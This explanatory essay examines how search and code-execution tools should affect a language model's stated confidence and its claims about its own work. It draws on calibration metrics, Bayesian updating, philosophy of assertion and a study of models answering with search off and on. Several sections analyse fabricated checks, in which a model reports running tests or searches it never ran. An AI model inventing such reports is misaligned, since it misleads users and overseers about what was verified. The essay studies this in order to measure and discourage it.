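# How access to search, code and other checking tools should change what an AI model claims to know

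## What a model can check, and how its confidence is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece (a token) at a time, using patterns it learned in training. The first widely used chatbots answered from training alone. Most current systems can also search the web, run code or query a database before they reply. That ability should affect how sure a model sounds, when it contradicts a user or a source, and what it tells people about where an answer came from. But people can confuse being able to check an answer with having checked it. A model may have the tools and not use them, and it may write "I checked this" either way.

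Suppose a user asked in April 2024 how many countries belonged to NATO, and the model's training text ended in the summer of 2023. The model would probably answer 31, which was right that summer, before Sweden joined. Answering without tools, using only what the model learned in training, is called *closed-book* answering. With a web search, the same model could find NATO's own list of members, count 32 and correct itself. But it could also find a 2023 news article that gives 31, which would reinforce its wrong answer.

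Suppose the user wants a Python function that rounds a price to the nearest whole euro, with halves going up, so that 2.50 becomes 3. Without running code, a model may well write a single line that looks right and calls Python's built-in `round`. If the model can run code, it can test the function on 2.5. Python returns 2, because `round` sends exact halves to the nearest even number. This shows that the first answer was wrong, and the model can rewrite it. If it had tested only 3.5, Python would have returned 4, as the user wanted, and the model would have missed the error.

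Researchers call a model *tool-augmented* when it has such tools available, whether or not it uses them on a given question.

### How a tool call works

A model can only write text, so it cannot open a web page or start a program itself. In a tool call, other software, which developers call the *harness*, acts on some of that text.

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, divides the procedure into five steps. The harness sends the model the user's question with a description of each tool. The model replies with a request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. For the NATO question, it would name a search tool and supply the words "NATO member countries". The harness runs the search. It then sends the conversation back to the model with the result added, and the model writes either a final answer or another request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same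 division of labour: "The model never runs anything on its own." By default the model decides whether to request a tool, but a developer can force or forbid a call.

The result comes back as text, which the model has to interpret. *Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026) describes tool use as a cycle of thinking, acting and observing, and points out that the observation comes from outside the model, so it carries none of the probabilities that the model attaches to its own words. The text may contain all or part of the answer, or it may be an error message or empty. In each case the model continues writing from there, and no step in the basic loop compares the final answer with the result. A model can receive a list of 32 members and write 31, or treat an empty search as confirmation.

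A model's request to use a tool does not always lead to the tool being run. In Anthropic's system, for instance, the loop that executes web searches can hand control back to the customer's application while the conversation contains a search request but no result. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) therefore uses separate notation for proposed and executed calls. It also distinguishes the text given to the model from the log that an assessor sees afterwards, which may include facts the model never received, such as a fault that the testers planted. This distinction matters for assigning blame, because a model that faithfully reports a corrupted result makes a false statement about the world even though it accurately describes what it received.

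### Search tools and execution tools

The NATO search and the Python run can establish different things. A *search tool* returns documents or data that someone else wrote, which may be wrong, old or about something else. An *execution tool* runs a program, a calculation or a proof check and returns the result. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between "evidence tools" and "verification tools". It describes web search output as noisy and open-ended, and a code interpreter's feedback as deterministic.

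Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that most tools fall somewhere on a spectrum between the two types. They place SQL, the standard language for querying databases, on the execution side. The same query on the same data returns the same rows every time, but people entered those rows, so a correct query can still return an address that the customer left years ago.

The rounding function already showed the limit of an execution result. Running `round(3.5)` leaves little doubt about what Python does with 3.5, but it doesn't show whether that was the right thing to run.

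Tools cannot remove all uncertainty. "What is the population of Paris?" has one answer for the city and a much larger one for the urban area, and more searching will not reveal which the user meant. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the standard terms *aleatoric* for uncertainty that comes from ambiguity in the question and *epistemic* for uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Retrieval can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

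### Claims about the world and claims about the work

A *process claim* is a statement about what the model did, such as "I looked this up on NATO's website." Checking it requires different evidence from checking a claim about the world, such as "NATO has 32 members."

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes the evidence available for checking coding agents, which are models that work through a programming task over many tool calls. A session leaves the plan the agent stated, a log of its calls and its final report. The harness records the log as the calls happen, but the model writes the plan and the report, so either can differ from the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sort the statements in a report into actions ("I ran the tests"), non-actions ("I did not modify the config") and outcomes. A reader can test a claimed action by looking for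 the matching log entry, and a claimed non-action by checking that no entry touches the file.

Outcomes are harder to check, because the log may not record them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends its session by saying it has booked a flight. The flight is booked only if the airline's database contains a reservation, which the agent's statement doesn't prove.

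A model can describe its checks truthfully and still give a wrong answer, or describe them falsely and give a right one. A model that tried the rounding function only on 3.5 could truthfully write "I ran it and it gave the right result" even though the function was wrong. Another model might write that it had consulted NATO's website when it had made no search (a *fabricated check*), and still give the correct figure of 32. A test that scored only the answers would fail the first model and pass the second.

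### Stated confidence and calibration

*Stated confidence* is the probability a model gives, in words or numbers, that its answer is right, as in "I am 80% sure". Other signals of confidence are the probability the model assigns to each token it writes, which users don't see, and whether it hedges or declines to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that these signals are not interchangeable, since a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated statements, or the reverse.

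*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the confidence a model states before reasoning from the confidence it states afterwards, because the position of the number determines what information it can reflect. Likewise, confidence stated before a search cannot reflect what the search finds.

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer can't be calibrated. Measuring it requires a confidence figure for each answer and a judgment of whether that answer is right. The judgment is easy to make for a count of NATO members and much harder for an essay.

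Take ten invented closed-book answers, in which the model used three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE), for which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) is the usual reference, is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

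$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here that is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.10. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

The ECE depends on how the answers are grouped. If all ten are in one group, the average confidence is 0.62 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the ECE falls to 0.02 although no answer has changed, because overconfidence at 0.9 and underconfidence at 0.4 nearly cancel out. Groups can also be too small. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an example with nine predictions in five groups, where increasing the number of groups to ten leaves half of them empty and others with a single prediction.

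A worse defect is that a model can score well on ECE even when its confidence scores are no help to the user. If it had given each of these ten answers a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would be exactly 0, but a user couldn't tell which six to believe. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give this as the reason for reporting other measures alongside ECE.

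The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Each of the four right answers at 0.9 adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and the wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. At 0.4, the two right answers add 0.36 each and the two wrong ones 0.16 each. The wrong answer at 0.1 adds 0.01. The total is 1.90, which divided by ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.19. The wrong answer at 0.9 accounts for over two fifths of that total. The model that attached 0.6 to everything would score worse, at 0.24.

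If an answer has probability *q* of being right and the model states confidence *c*, the expected squared-error penalty is *q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*², which rearranges to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*c* − *q*)². The penalty is smallest when *c* equals *q*, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. The first term is the uncertainty that remains even then, and a good check can lower it by pushing *q* towards 0 or 1. The second term is the penalty for misstating *q*, and the model can lower it only by stating a confidence closer to *q*.

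The last measure, *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on the order of the confidence numbers, not their size. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of these bets that win, counting a tie as half a win, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Each of the four right answers at 0.9 beats three wrong answers and ties with the fourth, for a total of 14 points. The two right answers at 0.4 earn 2 points each, so the AUROC is 18/24, or 0.75.

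### More right answers, worse calibration

Suppose the same model answers the same ten questions with a search tool and gets seven right. Because it found a page for every question, it states a confidence of 1.0 on five answers, four of them right, and 0.9 on the other five, three of them right.

| | Closed-book | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.62 | 0.95 |
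| ECE | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.265 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.62 |

With search, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points and average confidence by 33, and every measure of confidence got worse. Whether the user is better off depends on how they use the confidence numbers. Someone who accepts every answer gets one more correct answer than before. Someone who acts only on answers at 0.9 or above used to act on five, one of them wrong, and now acts on all ten, three of them wrong. That threshold used to exclude three of the model's four mistakes and now excludes none.

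A model that says it has checked can do the same harm without giving a numerical confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that people tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and to double-check a right one that sounds hesitant. If a model wrongly answers "Probably 31, but I haven't looked it up," it prompts the user to look it up and soon find the mistake. If it answers "I checked, and it's 31," it offers evidence as well as an opinion, which gives the user a reason to skip the search that would have exposed the mistake. A user who sees only the reply can't tell whether the model read just one article from 2023 or didn't check at all.

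## What a check should do to confidence: the theory

In the last example, search raised the model's confidence much more than its accuracy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the change in confidence that a check justifies.

Suppose a model has written a program and is 70% sure it is correct. The model can run a set of tests that 95% of correct programs and 30% of incorrect ones pass. (A correct program can fail because a test itself contains a mistake.) Of 1,000 such programs, 700 are correct, and 665 of those pass. The other 300 are incorrect, and 90 of those pass too. So 755 programs pass, and 88% of them are correct. Of the 245 that fail, 35 are correct, or 14%.

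The calculation is quicker in odds:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, or how many times as probable the result is if the program is right as it is if the program is wrong. For a pass it is 0.95/0.30, about 3.2, which turns odds of 7 to 3 into about 7.4 to 1. For a failure it is 0.05/0.70, or 1/14, which turns the same 7 to 3 into 1 to 6.

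How much a pass should raise confidence depends mainly on how often wrong programs pass. If 60% of them did, a pass would justify only 79% confidence that the program is right. If the tests instead rejected 20% of right programs, a pass would still justify 86% confidence, though a failure would then justify 40%. A model that writes its own tests should therefore estimate how likely a wrong program is to pass them.

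### Before the result comes in

Before running the tests, the model has a 75.5% chance of ending up at 88% and a 24.5% chance of ending up at 14%. Weighted by those chances, the average is 70%, exactly where it started. The same is true of any check, because the two parts of the average are the probability that the program is right and passes and the probability that it is right and fails:

$$P(\text{pass})\,P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass}) + P(\text{fail})\,P(\text{right}\mid\text{fail}) = P(\text{right})$$

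So being able to run tests gives the model no reason to be more than 70% sure before it runs them. A model that states 88% because it expects a pass is ignoring the possibility of a failure, which is less likely but would lower its confidence by 56 points, while a pass would raise it by only 18.

A check can improve a model's expected Brier score, which falls from 0.21 if the model correctly states 70% without running the tests to 0.11 if it runs them and then states 88% or 14%, depending on the result.

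The figures so far are for the original program. Suppose the model will rewrite any program that fails the tests, and that 80% of its rewrites are correct. Before it starts, it can say that the program it hands over will have an 86% chance of being correct (0.665 + 0.245 × 0.8). But if it then skips the tests, it will hand over the original program, and the chance will be 70% again.

### Tests that share a blind spot

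After a pass, the model might write a second set of tests that, taken alone, has the same pass rates of 95% and 30%. If the two sets' errors are independent, a second pass multiplies the odds by 3.2 again, to about 23 to 1, or a probability of 96%.

But the same model wrote both sets. If it misread the task as rounding halves down, both sets will list the wrong output as correct, and a program with the same error will pass both. Suppose that 90% of the wrong programs that passed the first set also pass the second, along with 99% of the right ones. The second pass then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 and raises confidence from 88% to 89%. Treating the sets as independent would give 96%, which implies that 4 in every 100 programs that pass both sets are wrong, when the actual number is 11.

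Rerunning the same tests on the same program adds no evidence if the outcome cannot vary. Search results can be redundant in the same way. If five websites copied the figure of 31 NATO members from one article, they would agree whether or not the figure was still right, so the model should count them as one source.

A procedure that would give the same result whether or not a claim was true may not count as a check. *Checking and Inquiry* discusses Melchior's view that checking requires a *sensitive* method, roughly one that would not indicate that a claim was true if the claim were false. It also discusses Ernest Sosa's example of someone who drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and predicts that it will soon reach the basement. Bags almost never get stuck, and Sosa holds that the person knows where this one will end up. But the person would have made the same prediction if the bag had stuck,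 so on Melchior's view the prediction is not a check, whereas looking in the basement would be. Similarly, a model that rereads its program and finds it convincing has not checked it if it would have found a wrong program just as convincing.

### When a search finds nothing

An empty search has a likelihood ratio too. Suppose the model searches the web for reports that the method in its program gives wrong results. If the method is popular, the search might find such a report 60% of the time when the program is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.40, about 2.4, and raises the model's confidence that the program is right from 70% to 85%. If only one company uses the method, the search might find a report 2% of the time when the program is wrong and 1% when it is right. Finding nothing then leaves the model's confidence at about 70%.

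A search that finds nothing can also count against a claim. Say a model is 70% sure that a software library contains a certain function, and it searches an index that lists 98% of the library's functions and nothing else. If the function isn't in the index, the model's confidence that it exists should drop to about 4%.

A search that never ran should not change the model's confidence, even if the model receives the same empty reply as it would from a search that found nothing. If the search service was down, it would have been down whether the program was right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the model stays at 70%. A test run that times out because the program never stops is a failed test, but a timeout caused by an overloaded server shows nothing about the program.

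### What a check is worth

A check can improve the model's average score even though it doesn't raise average confidence, because the model can act differently on different results. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and abstaining scores 0. At 70% confidence, answering scores 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.10 on average. The table divides that figure between the cases where the tests would pass and those where they would fail.

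| | Tests pass | Tests fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.485 | −0.385 | 0.10 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better choice in each column | 0.485 | 0 | 0.485 |

Without testing, a model has to choose one row and accept its total. If it tests first, it can answer when the program passes and abstain when it fails, for a total of 0.485. This gains 0.385 by avoiding the loss from submitting programs that fail, so the tests are worth running if any penalty for running them is smaller than that. If the model also rewrites the failed programs and 80% of the rewrites are right, the total rises to 0.583.

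The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a free observation never lowers the expected value of a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof, which generalises the table. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the entry for act *j* and result *k*. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The left side adds up the best entry in each column, so it is at least as large as the right side, which is the best row total. The two sides are equal only when a single act is best whatever the result. For instance, if a wrong answer lost 0.1 points instead of 2, the model would do better to answer even at 14% confidence, and running the tests would not improve its decision.

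Good was replying to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell shows that Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had raised the same question in 1931 and answered it in a similar way. In her example, a card drawn from a full pack lies face down, and the chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. Then someone notices a mark on its back, and only 1/5 of the marked cards are court cards. Both figures are correct for the evidence they use. Similarly, a model that states 70% without testing is not miscalibrated, but it will make worse decisions because it has less evidence than it could have had.

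Good applied the argument to evidence a person already has by treating a look at their own records as another observation. A model is in the same position when its conversation already contains a test log. Using the log takes almost no work, so the model's answer should never ignore it.

The theorem applies only when the observation is free, in time and effort as well as money. On the received view, which Wheeler describes as a piece of "Bayesian lore", all apparent exceptions to Good's principle are cases where learning was not really free. For a model, checking takes computing time and makes the user wait. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a probability somewhere between 50% and 80%, under the plausible decision theories for such agents.

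For language models, the condition most likely to fail is that the agent must respond correctly to what it observes. Suppose a model is 60% sure that a program is correct. Under the scoring above it should abstain, because answering has a positive expected score only when confidence exceeds two thirds. It then runs the program once, and the program doesn't crash. If 99% of correct programs and 90% of incorrect ones would also run without crashing, the model's confidence should rise only to 62%, and it should still abstain. If it treats the clean run as proof and answers, it loses an average of 0.13 points per program compared with not running the program at all.

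The same calculation shows when to stop testing. After one pass, with confidence at 88%, a second set of tests is worth another 0.12 points if it is independent of the first, but the set that shares the first one's blind spots is worth only 0.015. Rerunning the original tests is worth nothing.

### "I checked" as testimony

A user who reads "I ran the tests and they passed" learns of the tests only through the model's statement. If every such report is true, the user can go from 70% to 88% along with the model. But suppose that a share *f* of the reports is invented and that the invented ones always describe a pass. The likelihood ratio of a reported pass is then

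$$\frac{f + (1-f)\times 0.95}{f + (1-f)\times 0.30}$$

| Share of reports invented | User's confidence after a reported pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 86% |
| 0.4 | 80% |
| 1 | 70% |

The decline is gentle because these tests were only moderately informative. Invented reports weaken a strong check more. If 95% of right programs but only 2% of wrong ones pass a thorough test suite, a real pass justifies 99% confidence. A reported pass justifies 95% confidence at *f* = 0.1 and only 85% at *f* = 0.4. However good the tests are, a reported pass can never multiply the odds that the program is right by more than 1/*f*. A developer who wants users to be able to rely on a model's reports will therefore eventually gain more by preventing invented ones than by improving the tests.

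The formula assumes that the model invents reports equally often for right and wrong programs, but it might do so more often when it is stuck. If it invents a pass for 5% of right programs and 40% of wrong ones, it does so for 15.5% of all programs, and a reported pass justifies 79% confidence. If it invented passes at that 15.5% rate for both right and wrong programs, a reported pass would justify 85% confidence.

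Even a truthful report can mislead by leaving something out. Suppose the model can try up to three independent sets of tests, stops at the first pass and mentions only that one. A wrong program then has a 66% chance of passing at least once, compared with 30% for a single set. A user who knows the model does this should be 78% confident that the program is correct, but one who doesn't know will be 88% confident.

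The user also needs to know how the model arrived at its number, because they can't tell from the number alone whether another check would help. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes asked whether, of two equal probabilities, people should prefer to act on the one that rests on more knowledge, and he called the question "highly perplexing" (quoted in Torsell). The difference is clear, though, for a user deciding whether to run tests. If the model is 88% sure from memory, running them is worth 0.12 points under the scoring above, but if it is 88% sure because it already ran them, running them again is worth nothing.

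### When a flat statement is in order

A model sometimes writes "This program is right" without giving a number for its confidence. Philosophers have long debated what entitles a speaker to make such a flat statement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* gives Timothy Williamson's answer as "One must: assert that p only if one knows that p". Williamson thinks this rule defines assertion, as the rules of chess define chess. Someone who asserts something without knowing it is like someone who gives an order without the authority to do so.

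Everyday conversation provides some support. People respond to a statement with "How do you know?", and the speaker can't dismiss the question by replying that they never claimed to know. G. E. Moore noticed that "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could be true.

*Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* (1996) describes a lottery with 20 million tickets and one winner. Before the draw, it is fine to say of a ticket "It's probably a loser" but not "It's a loser". The paper's working hypothesis links this to the fact that the holder doesn't know the ticket will lose. *Probability and Assertion* also uses a lottery to argue that high probability has no connection with whether a flat statement is acceptable.

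If so, a high probability alone never entitles a model to say "This program is right." The ticket holder has no evidence that would have been different if the ticket had won. Someone who has read the winning number in a newspaper has such evidence and can say "I lost," even though newspapers misprint numbers more often than once in 20 million. A model that has run good tests is like the newspaper reader, while one that relies on its usual success rate with such programs, however high, is like the ticket holder. Sosa's rubbish chute example is a problem for this distinction, because the person in it seems to know without any such evidence.

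Williamson's critics mostly find his rule too strict, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys their alternatives. Weiner requires only that a statement be true, and points out that people accept predictions even though nobody knows how they will turn out. Douven requires the statement to be rationally credible, and Lackey requires it to be reasonable to believe. Under either of their rules, a model could properly say that a well-tested program was right, even if the program later proved wrong. Some defenders of Williamson's rule reply that such a speaker has broken it but has a good excuse. Douven and Lackey also have to explain why "It's a loser" sounds wrong, since their rules allow it. Stanley proposes a stricter rule than Williamson's, requiring certainty, which would rule out flat statements about almost any program.

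Lackey's rule is the easiest to apply to a language model because it does not require speakers to believe what they say. People can use it without deciding whether a model has beliefs.

Goldberg argues that the standard for making a claim varies with the conversation, depending partly on what speaker and listener can reasonably take each other to believe, including how good the available information is likely to be. On this view, a tool matters even before the model uses it. An unused tool leaves the model's confidence at 70%, but a user who can see that the model can run code may reasonably take "This works" to mean that the model ran the program. The model should then either run it or add that it hasn't.

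The choice of rule makes little difference to process claims such as "I ran the tests". If the model never ran them, the claim is false, so Weiner's and Williamson's rules both forbid it. Lackey's rule forbids it too, because nothing in the session would make it reasonable to believe. The rules differ when the harness gives the model a false result. If the harness reports a faked pass, the model could properly write "The tests passed" under Lackey's rule but not under Williamson's.

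### Is there a duty to check?

A model that has tests available, doesn't run them and states 70% confidence has said nothing wrong, but it may still have been wrong not to run them. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford, best known for the principle that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, would probably have said that the model should have run the tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* explains that Clifford thought people also have to gather evidence.

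Evidentialists deny that rational belief involves a duty to gather more evidence. They hold that only the evidence a person already has can justify a belief. Feldman and Conee (1985) say that the taste of sugar justifies disbelieving that sugar is sour, and that evenly balanced evidence justifies neither belief nor disbelief. Feldman later wrote that whether to gather more evidence is a moral or prudential question. *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering*, by Flores and Woodard, quotes that passage and others like it. Thomas Kelly writes that a person's reasons to run an experiment depend on their goals, but what they should believe once the results are in does not. Stewart Cohen thinks that anyone who calls the search for evidence a requirement of rationality has confused rationality with curiosity.

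On the other side, Hall and Johnson argued in 1998 that a duty to seek evidence follows from a more basic duty to believe truths. Flores and Woodard find that claim implausibly strong and unlikely to convince an evidentialist. They argue instead that no sharp line separates the evidence people have from the evidence they could easily get. They also point out that people criticise lazy or one-sided research as bad thinking, not just as a moral failing. They answer the objection that such a duty would never end by saying that other demands can override it and that it leaves people some discretion. Mcwilliams (2023) argues in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire* that evidentialists are themselves committed to duties of inquiry, because having evidence sometimes requires inquiry on plausible accounts of what having it means.

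With language models, it is even harder to distinguish having evidence from being able to get it. A test log may be in the conversation or in a file the model could open, or it may not exist yet but take only one command to produce.

In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* ("zetetic" comes from the Greek for seeking), Friedman (2020) proposes that anyone who wants to figure out the answer to a question ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out. This principle conflicts with ordinary rules about evidence. In her example, someone spends an hour outside Grand Central Station counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. The ordinary rules permit that person to form any belief the evidence supports, including beliefs about everything going on in the street, but the count will fail unless the person ignores nearly all of that activity. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic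 Turn?*, replies that the norms of inquiry are practical, and *Inquiry and the epistemic* argues that the two sets of norms answer different questions.

This dispute matters less when a user has asked for working code, because the request gives the model a goal. Even an evidentialist can then agree that the model has a practical reason to run any tests that are worth the effort. Both sides can also agree that 70% is the right confidence for the untested program. They disagree about whether a model that honestly states 70% and never runs the tests has reasoned badly or has only been unhelpful.

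A duty to check would also need a stopping point. Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, describes someone who keeps going back to see whether the stove is off, then calls a neighbour, then a friend. She writes that repeating the same test soon becomes idle. She faults even someone who learns something from every new test, partly because reopening a question means suspending judgment about it. On that view, a model that is still testing a program should not yet tell the user that it works. Woodard disagrees in *Why Double-Check?*, arguing that people can double-check what they already know, and that doing so can make them more certain, less easily shaken and more sensitive to error. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* defends a duty to check again when a trustworthy source gives someone reason to think their own reasoning has gone wrong. A user's objection sometimes gives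 a model such a reason.

### What each situation warrants

The table applies these results to the program that the model was 70% sure of. The weak check is running the program once without a crash, which happens with 99% of right programs and 90% of wrong ones. The strong check is the thorough test suite that only 2% of wrong programs pass. The row for a failed tool assumes that the failure was unrelated to the program.

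| Situation | Confidence | What the model can say about the program | What it can say about its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 70% | "This is probably right." | "I can't run code here, so it's untested." |
| Tool available but unused | 70% | "This is probably right." | "I haven't run it." |
| Tool failed | 70% | "This is probably right." | "I tried to run the tests, but the interpreter didn't respond." |
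| Weak check passed | 72% | "This is probably right." | "It runs without crashing. I haven't checked the output." |
| Model's own tests passed | 88% | "This is very likely right." | "It passed the tests I wrote, which could share my misreadings of the task." |
| Strong check passed | 99% | "This is almost certainly right," or, under all but the strictest rules, "This is right." | "It passed the project's full test suite." |
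| Model's own tests failed | 14% | "This is probably wrong." | "It failed the tests I wrote." |

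## Comparisons with and without web search

A model's accuracy and abstention rate without search, or "closed-book", provide a baseline for measuring how search changes its confidence. In its 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with each major model, Anthropic scores closed-book factual questions as right answers minus wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. Out of 100 questions, a model that answers all of them and gets 50 right scores 0, while a model that answers only 60 and gets 45 right scores 30. An answer with probability *q* of being right is worth *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 on average, so a closed-book model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. A model that is 40% sure should therefore abstain if it is closed-book, but if it can search, it can look for the answer instead.

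*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of frontier models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, and larger models and more reasoning effort generally helped. However, some newer models were worse calibrated than older ones.

### The same questions, with search off and on

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) asked four models 783 factual questions, once with web search disabled and once with it enabled. The runs in the current version date from August 2026, but the models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were older than the best available then. Each question includes a date, such as "Who was the president of Mozambique in 1996?", and concerns a fact from before the models' training ended. With search enabled, the models could search at most twice, and they were not prompted to search. They gave a confidence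 between 0 and 1 with every answer. Another 288 questions ask about the present, and their answers had changed since training, so a model could get them right only by searching.

| | GPT-5-mini | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older facts, closed-book: right | 52.3% | 41.4% | 75.5% | 73.1% |
| Older facts, with search: right | 84.6% | 74.7% | 90.7% | 86.8% |
| ECE, closed-book | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
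| ECE, with search | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Brier score, closed-book | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Brier score, with search | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Newer facts, with search: right | 68.4% | 60.8% | 71.4% | 66.2% |

The older facts were available before training ended, but the models hadn't necessarily learned them. Without search, Haiku 4.5 missed well over half of them. If all its misses were wrong answers rather than refusals, Anthropic's scoring would give it −17 per 100 questions, which is worse than if it had answered none. With search, it would score +49.

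On the newer facts, the models didn't search on 6% to 12.5% of the questions, even though the questions included cues such as "currently". All of those answers were wrong. Kale recorded the models' confidence only for the older facts, so the results don't show whether the models sounded less sure when they hadn't searched.

Most of the newer answers were easy to find. When Kale ran a Google search for each question and gave the model a summary of the top two results, accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%. The comparison is between two whole systems with different search engines, so it can't show how much of the shortfall was due to the models.

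Two annotators read a sample of the wrong answers that followed a search and looked for the first step that went wrong. On the older facts, they blamed bad queries for 50% to 60% of the errors, bad sources for 23% to 40%, and misreadings of good sources for 11% to 17%, depending on the model. On the newer facts, bad sources were about as common as bad queries. When asked who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016, the model searched for "OKF CEO" and answered Renata Avila, but the right answer was Pavel Richter. To the question about Mozambique, a model answered Samora Machel, based on a newspaper article from 1975.

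Errors of this kind are hard for a model to notice. A search for "OKF CEO" will return a name regardless of who held the job in 2016, and the page it comes from may be accurate. The result has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the user's question (see the previous section), even if it looks like good evidence.

### What a second search means

In Kale's results for the older facts, accuracy fell as the number of searches rose. GPT-5-mini was right 94% of the time when it didn't search, 86% after one search and 65% after two. For Haiku 4.5 the figures were 79%, 78% and 35%. Kale takes this as a sign that unnecessary searches can harm performance, but searching was optional, and the models presumably searched more on hard questions.

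Haiku's results support this. It searched on 681 of the 783 questions. Closed-book, it had answered 36% of those correctly, compared with about 79% of the 102 questions where it didn't search, so it was fairly good at searching where it needed to. Searching raised the 36% to 74%, correcting 295 of 438 wrong answers and making 33 of 243 right answers wrong.

A model usually searches a second time because the first search didn't settle the question. Haiku should have been much less sure of its answers after two searches than after one. A model could easily get this backwards and state more confidence because a second search seems more thorough.

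### Did search make the models overconfident?

The published figures don't support Kale's conclusion that all four models became systematically overconfident once they could search. They rule out the simplest version of that claim, in which a model's confidence is too high at every level.

If a group of answers has accuracy *a* and a higher confidence *c*, the gap *c* − *a* can't be larger than the group's error rate, 1 − *a*. So if a model is overconfident in every group, its ECE can't exceed its overall error rate. The Brier score has the same limit, because each group's average penalty, *a*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *a*)*c*², is greatest at *c* = 1 for confidence between *a* and 1, and there it equals 1 − *a*. A model that is certain of every answer reaches both limits.

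| With search | Error rate | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.154 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.253 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 0.093 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.132 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

All eight scores are above the limit, although Haiku's ECE only just exceeds it. If the scores are correct, the models must have been underconfident, giving low confidence to many right answers.

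Even that can't explain Sonnet 4.6's numbers. The expected Brier penalty, from the first section, is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*c* − *q*)². With 86.8% of answers right, the first term averages at most 0.868 × 0.132, or 0.115. The second averages at most the ECE of 0.21, because squaring a gap smaller than 1 shrinks it. The Brier score should therefore be at most 0.325. Confidence can vary within each group, which raises the limit to about 0.36 if there were ten groups of equal width. The reported score is 0.41, so at least one of the three Sonnet figures is probably wrong.

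The counts of right and wrong answers have a separate problem. For each model, Kale tabulates how answers changed on the questions where the model searched. These are a subset of the 783 questions, so they can't include more errors than the full set.

| | Wrong closed-book: searched questions | Wrong closed-book: all questions | Wrong with search: searched questions | Wrong with search: all questions |
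|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 363 | 373 | 143 | 121 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 438 | 459 | 176 | 198 |
| GPT-5 | 418 | 192 | 131 | 73 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 372 | 211 | 138 | 103 |

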